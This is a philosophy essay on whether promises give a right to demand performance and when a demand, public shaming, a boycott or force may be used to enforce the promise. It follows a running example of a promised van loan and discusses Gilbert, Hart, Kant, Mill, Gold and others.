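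Sreenivasan next argues that demanding is only one way of controlling another person's duty. Hart, writing about law, listed three others. A right-holder can cancel the duty or leave it in place, sue or not sue if the other person breaks it, and insist on compensation or waive it. Sreenivasan suggests adding demanding to the list, since Ben pointedly refuses to let Ana off when he demands the van. He asks why a theory of rights should single out this form of control, and whether anyone can explain it without also explaining the power to release. These are good questions, because release fits awkwardly into Gilbert's account. Gilbert also faces the will theory's problem with people who can't exercise control. Ana's two-year-old nephew can't demand his day at the beach, and he can't enter into a joint commitment to go there either.

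Finally, Sreenivasan thinks that Raz may have solved Gilbert's problem without noticing. Sreenivasan argues that if Ben's interests are weighty enough to put Ana under a duty, they must also be weighty enough to give Ben standing to demand that she perform it, since imposing the duty is harder to justify. This does not follow, because an interest may support a duty without supporting the standing to demand its performance. A hospital patient's need for company may give her friends a duty to visit her, but the visits might be worth less to her if she could demand them.

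### Rights that nobody agreed to

In *A Note on Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands*, Kamm (2021) questions how Gilbert relates demand-rights to directed duties. Kamm bases rights on the moral status of the people who have them. She agrees with Gilbert that on this view a person can have a right to something without having the standing to demand it. But she thinks that if a prisoner has a right not to be tortured, his guard has a duty to him in particular not to torture him, and she takes Gilbert to deny this.

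Gilbert replied in a 2025 paper that has the same main title as her book, *Rights and Demands*. She says most theorists assume that a duty to someone is a plain duty plus a further fact, such as that the duty serves that person's interests or that he can waive it. She calls this the "duty-plus" assumption and does not make it herself. She uses "Ana's duty to Ben" and "Ben's standing to demand the van" to describe the same relation. Kamm and Gilbert may both be right about the guard, because they mean different things by a duty to someone.

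The reply clears up a misunderstanding, but if the three equivalent statements describe a single relation, none of them can explain the others, and the joint commitment must explain all three. Where there is no joint commitment, as between the prisoner and the guard, Gilbert can still say that the guard acts terribly and that the prisoner may complain and blame him, but not that the prisoner has the authority, in her sense, to demand that he stop.

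Watson (2023), in *Chloe and Fern, Cam and Donna*, reconstructs Gilbert's argument that there are no moral demand-rights. On her view, a demand-right needs a ground and can't just "be there". Joint commitment is the only convincing ground found so far, so it is reasonable to suppose there is no other. But Gilbert also holds that nobody can will a moral right or obligation into existence, so a joint commitment can't produce a moral demand-right. Her conclusion still allows people to have moral rights. As Oberdiek (2019) explains in *Review of "Rights and Demands"*, she denies only that human rights are demand-rights. Watson finds the conclusion startling and is not persuaded by it, but he allows that it may conflict less with ordinary moral views than it seems to, because "demand-right" is a technical term.

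The argument depends on how thorough the search for other grounds has been. Your authority to tell a man to get off your foot, if you have it, presumably comes from the foot being yours. Gilbert may fairly ask how that gives you authority over him, but the lack of an answer so far is a weak reason to conclude that you have no such authority. People were surely entitled to make this demand before there was any theory of why. Gilbert herself is cautious, and writes that it is "at least not clear" that demand-rights exist without joint commitments.

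Watson also doubts that a joint commitment always creates demand-rights. For Gilbert, anyone who makes an agreement has standing to demand that the other party keep it, whatever its content or circumstances. Her robber has no standing to demand your wallet. But if he makes you promise at gunpoint to bring him money on Tuesday, and that counts as a promise, then oddly he will have standing to demand the money on Tuesday. Gilbert can add that he wouldn't be justified in using that standing and that, all things considered, you shouldn't pay. Most people would say more simply that he has no standing because he used a gun.

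### If promises bind through a useful practice

Gilbert and most of her critics agree that Ana owes the van to Ben, though some philosophers doubt even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of promising into four main types, by whether the obligation comes from a special power of the promisor, the expectations she creates, a joint commitment or a convention.

Hume held a view of the last type. He thought that a promise would make no sense before people had a convention of promising, and that even if it did, it would create no moral obligation. In his example, two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to bring it in. If the farmer whose corn is ripe today has no way to assure his neighbour of help tomorrow, he may get no help, and both lose their harvests. A practice of promising solves this problem. On Hume's view,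 people ought to keep their promises because everyone benefits from the practice.

But if everyone benefits, it is hard to see why Ana should owe the van to Ben more than to Cara. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy accepts that, morally, she doesn't. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All the Rest*, Murphy (2025) starts from Hume's view and argues mainly against Raz, who held that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy objects that a power might be desirable without existing. He acknowledges that conventionalists like himself must deny the common-sense assumption that a promisor owes performance to the promisee and not to society at large.

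He thinks that common sense confuses promising with something that usually accompanies it. In an example he takes from Neil MacCormick, Macdonald lowers a rope from the top of a cliff to Jones, who is on the beach below with the tide coming in. Jones waits for the rope instead of running for the path. If Macdonald drops the rope, he wrongs Jones in particular. Macdonald made no promise, but he led Jones to rely on him, and he would owe it to Jones to hold on even if they were the last two people alive. Most promises also lead the promisee to rely on them, so breaking one usually wrongs the promisee in this way too.

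To separate the two, Murphy describes a promise that nobody has relied on yet. On Sunday two farmers, Kurt and Bert, agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls the deal off. Bert has had no chance to make other arrangements, so he is no worse off than he was that morning. Murphy argues that, considering only the two farmers' interests, Kurt could reasonably reject a principle that held him to the deal. Perhaps he could, but many people in Kurt's place would ask Bert to let them off, and would feel that they had treated him badly if they simply told him it was over. Gilbert's account explains this easily. Murphy would presumably say that these people are following the rules of the practice.

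On Murphy's view, Ben's standing is much weaker than it looks. Under the rules of promising, Ben may demand the van as the promisee and Cara may not, much as a chess player may insist that her opponent move the piece he touched. But Murphy denies that breaking such a rule automatically wrongs anyone morally. People also have a moral reason to support a useful practice, and perhaps to call others to account when they don't comply with it, but Cara has that reason as much as Ben does.

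Ben has a moral claim of his own only if he reasonably relied on Ana, for example by turning down a cheap hire van on Wednesday. Even then, he can claim only that she not leave him worse off, and she could meet that claim by paying the difference. Not everyone who relies on a statement has such a claim. In Murphy's example, Bruce Springsteen tells a passer-by that he will tour Australia in January, the news spreads online, and fans book expensive flights. If Springsteen changes his mind a few days later, Murphy thinks he isn't responsible for the cost of their tickets, partly because he neither intended anyone to rely on him nor was reckless about it. Cara, who lost a deposit after overhearing Ana's offer, would have no claim against Ana for it either.

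Murphy doesn't defend Hume's view in this paper, so a reader who already believes that Ana owes the van to Ben has no strong reason to stop believing it. His objection to Raz doesn't apply to Gilbert either, since she never infers that people can bind themselves from the claim that it would be good if they could. The difference between Murphy and Gilbert is clearer if we imagine that Macdonald and Jones really are the last two people alive, and that Macdonald promises, once they are both safely off the beach, to help Jones mend his roof in the morning. For Gilbert, the two of them have done everything needed to give Jones the standing to demand that help. Murphy seems committed to saying that Jones can demand it only if he has come to rely on it, because there is no wider society left to benefit from the practice.

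## Whether a demand is already a kind of force

On Friday evening Ben tells Ana, "You promised me that van, and I need it at nine tomorrow." He doesn't shout or take the spare key. Ana may still feel that he is forcing her, and some philosophers would agree. John Skorupski wrote that "demanding is already a form of enforcement". According to Sreenivasan's review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gilbert quotes this remark with approval. She thinks a demand can be purely verbal force, and she follows Hart in finding something fitting about using force to get what one has a right to.

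If Skorupski is right, Ben's standing to demand would already permit him a little force, and the only question about enforcement would be how much more he may use. Gilbert doesn't go that far, and Sreenivasan notes that she does not have coercion in mind.

### The threat in a demand

The best evidence for Skorupski's view is the blame that a demand implies. Most people will go to some trouble to avoid blame, so once Ben has demanded the van, refusing is worse for Ana than it was before. Perhaps a demand differs from a threat to smash her windscreen only in how much worse it makes refusing. The philosopher John Searle similarly thought that requests and demands differ only in strength.

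Some well-known definitions of coercion seem to cover demands too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of the conditions in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, which shaped most later work on the subject. Roughly, Ben coerces Ana if he wants to stop her keeping the van at home and tells her he will do something to make that less attractive, and she believes him and gives in partly for that reason. A successful demand backed by blame appears to meet all of these conditions. The encyclopedia excludes mere disapproval from coercion, but only by stipulation, which leaves open whether blame differs from other threats in more than degree.

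In Grazer Philosophische Studien (2014), Peter Schaber rejects Searle's view. A request leaves the other person free to say no, but a demand from someone with the authority to make it does not. If Ana had promised nothing and Ben had just asked for the van, he might be disappointed by her refusal, but he couldn't blame her for it.

Schaber also denies that every demand exerts pressure. In one example, a head of department writes to a colleague that she expects him to act as an examiner next Tuesday. She makes no threat, but her authority obliges him to do it. A thief's demand, by contrast, relies entirely on pressure. When you tell a man to get off your foot, you only make explicit a duty he already had, and Ben does the same when he demands the van.

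Skorupski could reply that a head of department has no need to threaten her colleagues, because they know what she can do to them. That may be true, but Ben has no such position. His demand might succeed simply because Ana is embarrassed to hear herself refusing what she promised.

### Telling Ana's friends

Eskens partly agrees with Skorupski. She allows that the threat of blame might be coercive, which would make demanding a type of enforcement, but she denies that demanding is only enforcement. She bases her reply on the difference between influencing how Ana thinks about her options and changing the options themselves.

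The difficulty is that a threat of blame can do both. Even before Ana answers, the demand burdens her, because reconsidering a decision uses up time and other resources, a point Nascimento takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. But a demand doesn't have to work through such burdens. Suppose Ana enjoys arguing and has all evening free, but wants to be fair to Ben. His demand may still change her mind by making her think again about what she owes him. The threat to smash her windscreen, by contrast, would work just as well if she had never promised him anything.

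Now suppose Ben adds, "If you don't bring it, I'll tell all our friends what you did." This threat does depend on the promise, because their friends wouldn't otherwise think worse of Ana for keeping her van at home. But it could work even if she didn't care about the promise, as long as she cared what their friends thought of her. Ben has added a bad consequence to refusing, so by Eskens's test he has begun to enforce the promise.

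Two of her examples support this. In one, a man who has promised to give a speech at a friend's wedding loses his nerve and heads for the exit, and another guest taps a glass and announces that the man will now speak. In the other, Chloe keeps putting off thanking Chiara, who saved her life, until Chloe's spouse threatens to cancel their holiday unless she does it by the end of the week. Eskens counts both as enforcement, although neither involves physical force. The wedding guest, like Ben, relies on what other people will think.

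Whether Ben's threat is also coercion depends on the theory of coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, divides these theories into moralised and non-moralised ones. On a moralised theory, a threat coerces only if it is illegitimate, usually because carrying it out would wrong the person threatened. An employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not coerce anyone. Ben presumably doesn't either, as long as he tells the truth, because Ana has no right to his silence about a broken promise.

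Some moralised theories add that a person can coerce someone by threatening to do something he is entitled to do, if the threatened act has no proper connection with what he wants. Kiener's example is a threat to report someone's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. If Ben threatened to reveal that Ana was having an affair, he would be blackmailing her, even though he has a claim to the van. A threat to tell their friends about the promise would at least be relevant to that claim.

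On a non-moralised theory, whether a threat is legitimate makes no difference to whether it is coercive. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces his victim. Ben's threat might then count as coercion if losing her friends' good opinion would hurt Ana badly enough.

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that most writers since Nozick have paid too much attention to pressure on the victim's will and too little to how one person becomes able to threaten another. He describes coercion as the use of a significant advantage in power to constrain what someone else can do. Police officers have such an advantage over suspects, and gangsters have one over shopkeepers. Ben has no such advantage over Ana. He can threaten to tell their friends, but the threat will have no effect if they decide he is being petty about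 a free van.

The example also exposes a weakness in Eskens's claim that enforcement presumptively violates the other person's rights, because some of her own cases don't seem to involve such a violation. In one, Bob has apologised and made amends to his neighbour Björn for his past loud parties, but Björn still shuns him. Bob tells Björn that he can come to the next party only if he starts treating Bob normally again. Eskens calls this coercion, yet Bob has no duty to invite Björn. It would be better to say that people can sometimes enforce a duty by using only their own liberties, and that this takes less justification than force does. Ben's threat to tell their friends would then be a mild form of enforcement that violates none of Ana's rights.

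### Thanks, apologies and vans

Eskens mainly discusses duties to express thanks, remorse or forgiveness. Many philosophers believe that nobody can properly demand or enforce such duties, and she distinguishes three things they might mean. Pressure might be unable to make someone perform the duty at all. It might produce the act but defeat the point of the duty. Or it might get the duty performed without defeating its point and still be wrong. She argues that each of these is true in some cases but that none is true of expressive duties in general.

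Those who think pressure can't succeed usually argue that people can't feel grateful or sorry to order. Eskens replies that a person may already have the feeling but fail to express it. More controversially, she suggests that even an insincere apology sometimes discharges the duty, because it gives the victim some recognition. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects that nothing we do to an offender can amount to *his* apologising. Eskens accepts that this is usually true, but friends can still push the nervous guest towards the microphone even though only he can give his wedding speech.

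To show that pressure needn't defeat the point of an apology, Eskens describes Amy, whose colleague Asef lost his job because of a nasty rumour she spread. Amy is truly sorry but too ashamed and frightened to face him. Weeks later they are at the same party. In one version, Asef tells her that this might be the time to finally apologise, and she does. In the other, Amy tries to slip away before he sees her, and her friend Avia pushes her back into the room. Eskens thinks that the apology would have been worth more unprompted but is still worth something to Asef.

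People who object to pressuring someone to give thanks usually point to how much choice she has about when and how to do it. A benefactor can't insist on dinner at a particular restaurant, for example. But Chloe's spouse insists only that she do *something* to thank Chiara. And sometimes only one chance is left, as when Elliot visits Ezra, who is dying. Ezra once saved Elliot's company from bankruptcy at great personal sacrifice, and Elliot has never thanked him. If a mutual friend says "Thank him!", it seems hard to object.

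These cases are convincing, but the strongest involve people who already want to do what they are pressured to do. Amy wants to apologise, and pressure helps her overcome her shame. But Ana simply doesn't want to lend the van. If Ben extracted an apology from her on Sunday, he might get little more than the words. If he pressured her into lending the van, that could still serve most of the point of her duty, though it might no longer be a friendly gesture. Whether the pressure would be wrong remains open.

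The two versions of Amy's story also show how a demand differs from force when both have the same result. After Asef speaks, Amy can still walk out and take the blame, whereas Avia's push puts her in the room with him regardless of what she wants.

### Mill on debts and public opinion

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that a duty may be "exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt", and that we don't call something a duty unless we think so. This resembles Skorupski's view extended to every duty, though Mill thought that a wrongdoer might deserve punishment by the law, by other people's opinion or only by his own conscience. Ana might therefore have a duty in Mill's sense even if a guilty conscience were the only appropriate punishment for breaking it. Mill also allowed that there can be good reasons not to exact a duty, even when the person who owes it would have no right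 to complain if it were exacted.

Mill also claimed that public opinion can coerce people as the law does. In *On Liberty* (1859) he listed "the moral coercion of public opinion" beside legal penalties as a means of controlling people. He thought opinion was as effective as law against anyone who depends on the goodwill of others, since such people "might as well be imprisoned" as prevented from earning a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is a wider notion of coercion than Hobbes, Locke or Kant had.

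In that passage Mill was defending people with unpopular beliefs. He did not object to public disapproval of someone who breaks a definite obligation to another person. The two claims are therefore compatible. Ana's friends may use their opinion to hold her to her promise, but they should remember that opinion can do a great deal of damage.

The amount of damage depends on Ana's circumstances. If she is retired, she may get a few cold looks in the pub. If she makes her living as a furniture mover in a small town, and Ben persuades everyone to hire somebody else, she could lose her income because of one Saturday.

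No customer owes Ana any business or needs a reason to leave, so each is at liberty to go elsewhere. But someone who organises a hundred customers to stay away until she makes amends has a power over her that no single customer had. He looks much more like a coercer, on both Anderson's account and Mill's, even though everyone involved is only choosing whom to hire.

Organised shaming raises the same problem and adds publicity. Mill thought we may avoid a person whose faults harm only himself, but shouldn't parade the avoidance. For wrongs against others, he allowed open reproach and, in grave cases, punishment. Ana wronged someone else, so her neighbours may reproach her openly, but a broken promise about a van is hardly grave enough for punishment.

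Boycotts and shaming can be coercive without being wrong, since nearly everyone accepts that coercion is sometimes justified. But their organisers need good evidence, standing and some sense of proportion, as does anyone else who enforces a duty. Proportion is especially difficult for a crowd, because a hundred annoyed customers each decide for themselves how long to stay away, with no judge to fix a sum and close the case. Ben can release Ana from her promise, but he can't stop other people from thinking badly of her. A campaign against a company, such as an AI developer, that has broken a public pledge can become disproportionate in the same way.

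### Losing the standing to demand

So far Ben has done nothing to weaken his position. But suppose that last month he promised to lend Ana his trailer, broke the promise because he didn't want to lend it, and has never been sorry. When he demands the van, she is likely to object that he can't insist she keep her promise when he didn't keep his.

Philosophers who write about standing to blame generally discuss three ways a person can lack it: hypocrisy, complicity and meddling. G. A. Cohen's "Casting the First Stone" (2006) distinguishes the retort to a hypocrite, "Look who's talking", from the retort to an accomplice, "You're involved in it yourself". If Cara persuaded Ana to back out so that the two of them could drive to the coast, Cara can hardly join Ben in rebuking Ana, even if Cara has kept every promise she ever made.

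A meddler may have always behaved well herself and had no part in the wrong, but the matter is none of her business. In his review, Sreenivasan points out that it is a moral question whose business a duty is, and that people have answered it differently in different times and places. In what he calls Anglo-Saxon culture, people don't generally think a stranger may insist that you repay a debt to somebody else. Cara might be meddling if she demanded the van, but Ben could not be.

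Ana still has to lend the van, because neither Ben's conduct over the trailer nor Cara's bad advice released her. This is a problem for Gilbert, who treats Ana's duty to Ben and his standing to demand the van as a single relation. If his hypocrisy destroyed the standing, it would also destroy the duty. Gilbert can avoid this by saying that Ben keeps his standing but isn't justified in using it. Since she distinguishes demanding from blaming in *Rights and Demands*, she can add that he has lost only the standing to blame. On Eskens's definition, though, a demand carries a threat of blame, so a hypocrite who demanded the van would be threatening Ana with blame he had no standing to deliver.

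Some philosophers go further and hold that a hypocrite's demand is void, so Ana may ignore it, although she still has her original reason to bring the van. R. Jay Wallace gave an argument for this view in a 2010 paper on hypocrisy and the equal standing of persons. When people blame each other, they rely on the idea that everyone is equally open to blame. A hypocrite treats his own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's, and so rejects the equality that his complaint depends on. This would explain why Ben could recover his standing by admitting that he had behaved badly over the trailer.

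Against this, one can argue that Ben's standing to demand the van comes from Ana's promise, not from his good character, and that she didn't make her promise conditional on his keeping his own. A creditor who never pays his debts can still ask you to pay yours. If a bad record made demands void, most people who wanted to get out of a promise could do so by finding a broken one in the promisee's past.

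Wallace's argument seems right to rule out Ben lecturing Ana on reliability, but the reply also seems right that he can still tell her the van is due at nine. If telling her that is a demand, it doesn't rely on any threat of blame from him, which counts against treating the threat as essential to a demand.

Hypocrisy also seems to undermine demands more than it undermines force. A man who thoughtlessly treads on other people's feet all day may still push you off if you stand on his foot and won't move, but he would sound ridiculous if he rebuked you for it. If a demand were only a milder form of force, his rebuke should be easier to justify than his push, but it is harder.

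## When a right to performance permits coercion

If a demand isn't simply a mild form of force, Ben needs further justification to take the van rather than just tell Ana that it is due. Some philosophers think his right to the van already provides it, because a right is by its nature something that people may enforce. If so, we only have to settle how much force is acceptable and who may use it. Others think that people may enforce only some rights, and Ben's right to borrow a van for free may not be one of them.

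### Hart's "special congruity"

It would be odd to force somebody to be generous, since a present extracted at gunpoint is hardly a present. Nobody finds it odd to force a thief to give back a wallet. In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), Hart wrote that there is "a special congruity in the use of force or the threat of force" to secure what is just or fair, or what someone has a right to. His reasoning, applied to Ben, goes roughly like this:

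1. Anyone who limits another person's freedom needs a justification.
2. To have a right is to have such a justification. Ben's doesn't depend on whether lending the van would be kind or useful. He has it because the promise lets him decide whether Ana must lend it.
3. Force is a way of limiting someone's freedom.
4. So force is a fitting way to secure what someone has a right to.

The word "limit" changes meaning between the second step and the third. On Monday Ana limited her freedom by taking on a duty, but nothing physically stopped her from keeping the van at home. According to course notes from Pomona College on Hart's essay, he meant control over another person's duty, which differs from physical control of the person, although he thought the two were related. To get from one to the other, Hart needs a further premise, perhaps that whoever may decide whether a person has a duty may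 also make her do it. That premise is doubtful, because a head of department may be entitled to tell a colleague to examine on Tuesday but not to march him to the examination room.

Hart also wrote that it is "in just these circumstances that coercion of another human being is legitimate". He could mean that coercion is legitimate *only* where justice, fairness or somebody's right is at stake, which would rule out forcing people to be generous. Or he could mean that it is legitimate *whenever* one of these is at stake. Ben needs the second claim, because the first could be true even if there were many rights that nobody may enforce.

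The main thesis of Hart's essay, if anything, supports Ana. He argued that if there are any moral rights, every adult capable of choice has an equal right to be free. This includes a right that others not coerce her "save to hinder coercion or restraint", and Ana isn't coercing or restraining anybody by leaving her van in the drive. Hart allowed for exceptions under special conditions, and he thought that promises create special rights. But to justify forcing Ana to perform, her promise must both give her a duty and remove her protection against being forced to fulfil it. Hart explains the first much better than the second.

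In *Hart on Natural Rights*, Harris (1972) argued that Hart meant his thesis to hold whatever moral stance a person takes, and that the thesis is untenable as it stands. Even if Harris is right, Ana doesn't lose much, because most people already believe that others may not coerce her without a good reason, whether or not this follows from the idea of a right.

### Kant on hindering a hindrance

Immanuel Kant tied rights to force more tightly in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he claimed that a right and an authorization to use coercion "mean one and the same thing". He argued for this as follows:

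1. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, meaning a law that applies equally to all.
2. A wrong is a use of freedom that hinders the freedom other people have under such a law.
3. Coercion also hinders freedom, namely that of the person coerced.
4. But coercion that opposes a wrong hinders only a hindrance to freedom, so it is consistent with everyone's freedom under the law.
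5. Such coercion is therefore right, and it would be a contradiction to say that a person has a right but that no one is authorized to coerce someone who infringes it.

The argument works well for the man standing on your foot. He is using his freedom to interfere with your body, and if you push him off, he loses only the freedom to keep doing so, which he never had under a law that applies equally to both of you. The argument also limits what you may do. *Kant's Justification of State Authority and Its Limits*, an article on Libertarianism.org, emphasises that for Kant coercion is legitimate only when it hinders a hindrance. You may push the man off, but you may not take his hat. The argument does not obviously cover threats either. Kant is thinking of force that physically blocks a wrong, whereas a threat works by frightening someone into changing her mind.

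But it isn't clear that Ana hinders Ben's freedom. If they had never spoken, she could have kept her van at home all weekend without hindering anybody, and Ben would have been without a van, as he is now. Kant thought that in a contract the promisee acquires the other person's performance, almost as he might acquire a thing. On that view, if Ben acquired Saturday's loan on Monday, Ana is now keeping something of his from him. The argument then depends mostly on this theory of what a promise transfers. Someone who thinks that Ana only put herself under a duty can accept every step about hindrances and still deny that Ben may take the van.

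Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who published his theory of right a year before Kant, also believed in a right of coercion, but he thought it needed a separate justification. Darwall (2014) sides with him against Kant. For Fichte, the proper response to a right is to acknowledge it by complying freely. If Ana grumbles on Friday but brings the van on Saturday because Ben has a claim to it, she has respected his right. If Ben tows it out of her drive while she is asleep, he still gets the van that morning, but she hasn't acknowledged his right. A theory that defines his right as permission to tow the van seems to leave out the acknowledgment he was asking her for.

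Darwall's argument shows only that Ben's right doesn't consist in permission to tow the van. He may still have that permission, but anyone who thinks so must argue for it separately. Kant's argument also leaves open who may coerce, because, as Ripstein (2009) explains in *Force and Freedom*, one person's choice to enforce a law has to be reconciled with the freedom of everyone bound by it.

### Defining a right by force

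Patterson's (2003) doctoral dissertation, *Enforceability and primary rights*, defends the most explicit version of the view, which he calls the enforceability thesis. According to this thesis, a person has a right if he has a claim and would be justified in taking action "up to and including harm" if the claim were dissatisfied or in imminent danger of becoming so.

Patterson's main argument is that if rights don't set out the conditions under which coercion is appropriate, they do nothing that duties, interests and other moral concepts couldn't do, and we could manage without them. Since we evidently can't, rights must set out those conditions. He adds that the thesis explains why people talk so much about rights during revolutions and political reforms. A crowd that says the king has violated its rights, rather than just criticising him as unkind, may be about to storm the palace.

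The weak premise is that rights would have no use if they didn't permit coercion. As Feinberg's Nowheresville shows, Ben needs a right even to release Ana or to complain to her, and he can do both without touching the van. Raz, in *Morality of Freedom*, also defines rights without mentioning force. The revolutionary examples are a selective sample, since people who are ready to fight will naturally appeal to the rights most worth fighting for, so they tell us little about the right to borrow a van.

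Patterson doesn't want rights to be impossibly strict. He treats them as principles that people adjust against their considered judgments about particular cases, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. He could therefore accept that nobody may injure Ana over a favour. But if no adjustment makes force acceptable in her case, his definition implies that Ben never had a right to the van. That would be surprising, because Ben has held people to promises and released them from promises all his life.

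### A lunch and a table

Gold, in *A Moral Rights Theory of Private Law* (2011), avoids this result by allowing for rights of both sorts. A moral right is weak if its breach would support only a demand or a rebuke, and strong if its breach would support force or the threat of force. A weak right and a strong right may have the same content, such as the performance of a promise, and differ only in what the right-holder may do when the other person won't perform. Gold compares this with Adam Smith's distinction between perfect and imperfect rights.

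Gold gives an example of a weak right in which X unconditionally promises to have lunch with Y, and Y does nothing in reliance on the promise. Five minutes later, X tells Y that she has changed her mind. Gold accepts that the promise binds X, but he thinks few people would find it legitimate for Y to force her to come to lunch. Y may rebuke her, and if one calls a rebuke coercion, Y may coerce her to that extent. He adds that this limit on force comes from morality, not the law.

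In Gold's example of a strong right, A and B live in a state of nature, with no courts or police. A agrees to give B a table if she helps him build his house for several hours. B does the work and asks for the table, but A refuses. Gold thinks B may then take it, presumably without violence, even if A objects. She may instead forgive him, but if she tries to take the table, A has a duty not to stop her. If the table is no longer available, she may insist on the next best thing, such as its value in money. Gold acknowledges that not everyone agrees about A's duty, since Ripstein's work suggests that A could appropriately resist in a state of nature.

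Most people would probably share both judgments, but the two cases differ in several ways. B has worked for hours while Y has done nothing, A has gained a half-built house from the agreement while X has gained nothing, and taking a table is much easier than forcing someone to go to lunch. We can change one difference at a time to find out which ones matter.

Suppose A promises B the table as a gift and changes his mind five minutes later. It would seem wrong for B to take it, so the table's portability can't be what entitles her to use force. Now suppose B builds the house in return for A's company at lunch. She has worked as hard as before, but she still may not force him to go to the restaurant. In a similar case of Gold's, A has promised to build B a house in exchange for her work on his. Gold thinks B may not force A to build it, although she may claim compensation. Whether B may use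 force therefore seems to depend on what she has done for A, while what she may use it to get depends on the kind of thing A promised.

### Does B own the table?

Gold's explanation is that B's labour gives her ownership of what A promised. When a promisee meets the terms of a conditional promise, the promisor's future action "now belongs to the promisee", and people may generally take back what belongs to them. Y did nothing to earn the lunch, so X's company still belongs to X. Gold presents it only as a hypothesis that ideas of ownership explain the harder cases of enforceable rights, and says that working it out would take at least one more paper.

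The first difficulty with this explanation is its appeal to labour. People who think that labour creates property usually mean that someone can come to own the thing they work on, such as a field they clear. But B worked on A's house, which she doesn't own, and did no work on the table. Only the agreement connects her work to it. She would presumably have just as good a claim to the table if she had paid for it with lottery winnings, which take very little labour to get.

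Meeting the condition, whether or not it took any work, does not seem enough to give B a strong right, because the condition may be trivial. If A says that B can have the table provided she rings him by six, and she rings at half past five, it is hard to believe that a phone call has turned a weak right into a strong one. Gold would need to say that the condition must be something given in exchange for the table, not just a formality. That is sensible, but it relies on an idea of fair exchange that ownership was supposed to explain.

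The ownership account also seems to justify too much coercion. If A's future action belongs to B once she has done her part, this should be as true of building a house as of handing over a table. Yet Gold denies that B may force A to build. He says that A's autonomy should override any enforcement right here, because forcing a person into a burdensome service can wrong him even when he has a duty to perform it. He is surely right, but then owning a performance doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compel it, and we need a separate account of which performances may be compelled.

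Whether B may take the table also depends on exactly what she bought. In *Who Owns What?*, the legal scholars Markovits and Schwartz distinguish a buyer who purchases the right to receive particular goods from one who purchases the right to receive their value. Only the first needs the goods themselves to get what she paid for. If B bargained for that particular table, she may be entitled to carry it off. If she and A understood that he would either deliver the table or compensate her, she owns something more like a sum of money, and she would be taking more than is hers if she carried off his table over his protests.

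Gold uses another case, for a different purpose, that suggests a simpler explanation. X pays Y some money by mistake, and Y receives it without realising. Y has done nothing wrong, but X may sometimes legitimately force him to return it. X seems entitled to use force because Y has something at X's expense. A has likewise gained at B's expense, by getting several hours of building work for nothing. This explains why B's position is so much stronger than Y's in the lunch case, and it doesn't require anyone to own another person's future actions. But it supports only a claim to the value of B's work. If the table is worth twice as much as that work, B could take it outright only if the agreement still counts for something in its own right, and we can't tell from the mistaken payment case how much it counts.

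The distinction between weak and strong rights is better supported than Gold's explanation of it, because one can be confident, even without knowing exactly why, that B may take the table and Y may not seize X.

### The van for free, relied on and paid for

In the original story, Ana promised Ben the van for nothing and withdrew the offer before he had acted on it. Gold would treat this as a longer version of the lunch example, so Ben may demand the van and rebuke Ana but not take it. Patterson must say either that Ben may eventually use force or that he has no right to the van. Under Kant's argument, Ben may take the van if Monday's promise transferred Saturday's use of it to him, but otherwise the argument gives him nothing. Hart's remark about congruity permits force on the stronger reading and leaves the question open on the weaker one.

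In the second version, Ben turned down a hire van at £60 on Wednesday because he was counting on Ana's. By Friday night the only one left costs £110, so Ana's refusal costs him £50. Kant's talk of hindrance fits better than before, since Ben would have had a van on Saturday if Ana had never said anything. Gold's position is harder to work out. He describes the weak right as arising from a promise without reliance, which suggests that reliance might make a difference. But his explanation depends on the promisee meeting a condition, and Ana never asked Ben to turn down other vans.

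Even if reliance justifies some force, it seems to justify it only to recover the £50, which Murphy would accept as the whole of Ben's claim. If the promisor pushes £50 through Ben's letterbox on Friday night, he can get his furniture moved for what he would have paid anyway, and he would struggle to argue that he also needs to take her van.

In the third version, Ben paid Ana £40 on Monday for the use of the van, and she has kept the money. This is close to the table case, and Gold would presumably let Ben take the van with the spare key under the flowerpot, at least where no court could help him. He would have to return it afterwards, because he paid only to borrow it. Kant, Patterson and the stronger reading of Hart all support the same conclusion.

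If Ana returns the £40 when she refuses, she is no longer better off at Ben's expense, so the explanation based on her gain would no longer apply. But Ben bargained for a van at £40 and now has to pay £110, so he is still £70 worse off than if she had kept the agreement. Anyone who thinks he may still take the van has to hold, as Gold does, that the agreement and the payment together gave him a claim to the performance itself.

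If Ana had also agreed to do the driving, Ben couldn't force her to drive, however much he had paid. The law similarly prefers compensation to forced performance. *Specific Performance*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, defends this preference on the ground that compensation imposes less on the promisor's later self. If Ana promised on Monday to drive on Saturday morning, she may have quite different plans by then, and making her pay compensation would intrude on her less than making her drive.

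### Necessity and proportion

Even a strong right doesn't permit every means of enforcing it. Gold quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought that even without any law, "not just any bit of violent self-help" would be permissible. Most writers on self-defence accept two limits, necessity and proportion, and both also apply to enforcing promises, with some changes.

Force is necessary only if nothing gentler would work. In the paid version, Ben has to ask first, and ask again in case Ana was only in a bad mood. If she offers to pay for the £110 van, he should probably accept, because the furniture will get moved without his going onto her drive to take hers. The van isn't due until nine on Saturday, so if he takes it on Friday night, Ana isn't yet obliged to lend it. By Saturday evening, the move is off and taking the van no longer gets him what she promised. He would only be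 getting even, or holding the van as security for compensation. The period in which force could secure performance is often short, and for many promises it never arrives, since the promisee learns of the breach only when it is too late.

Whether force is proportionate depends on how the harm it does compares with what the promise was worth to the promisee, regardless of how angry he is. Ben stands to lose some money and a Saturday. That might justify using a spare key, which deprives Ana of the van for a morning she had already sold, but it would not justify shoving her aside to get at the flowerpot.

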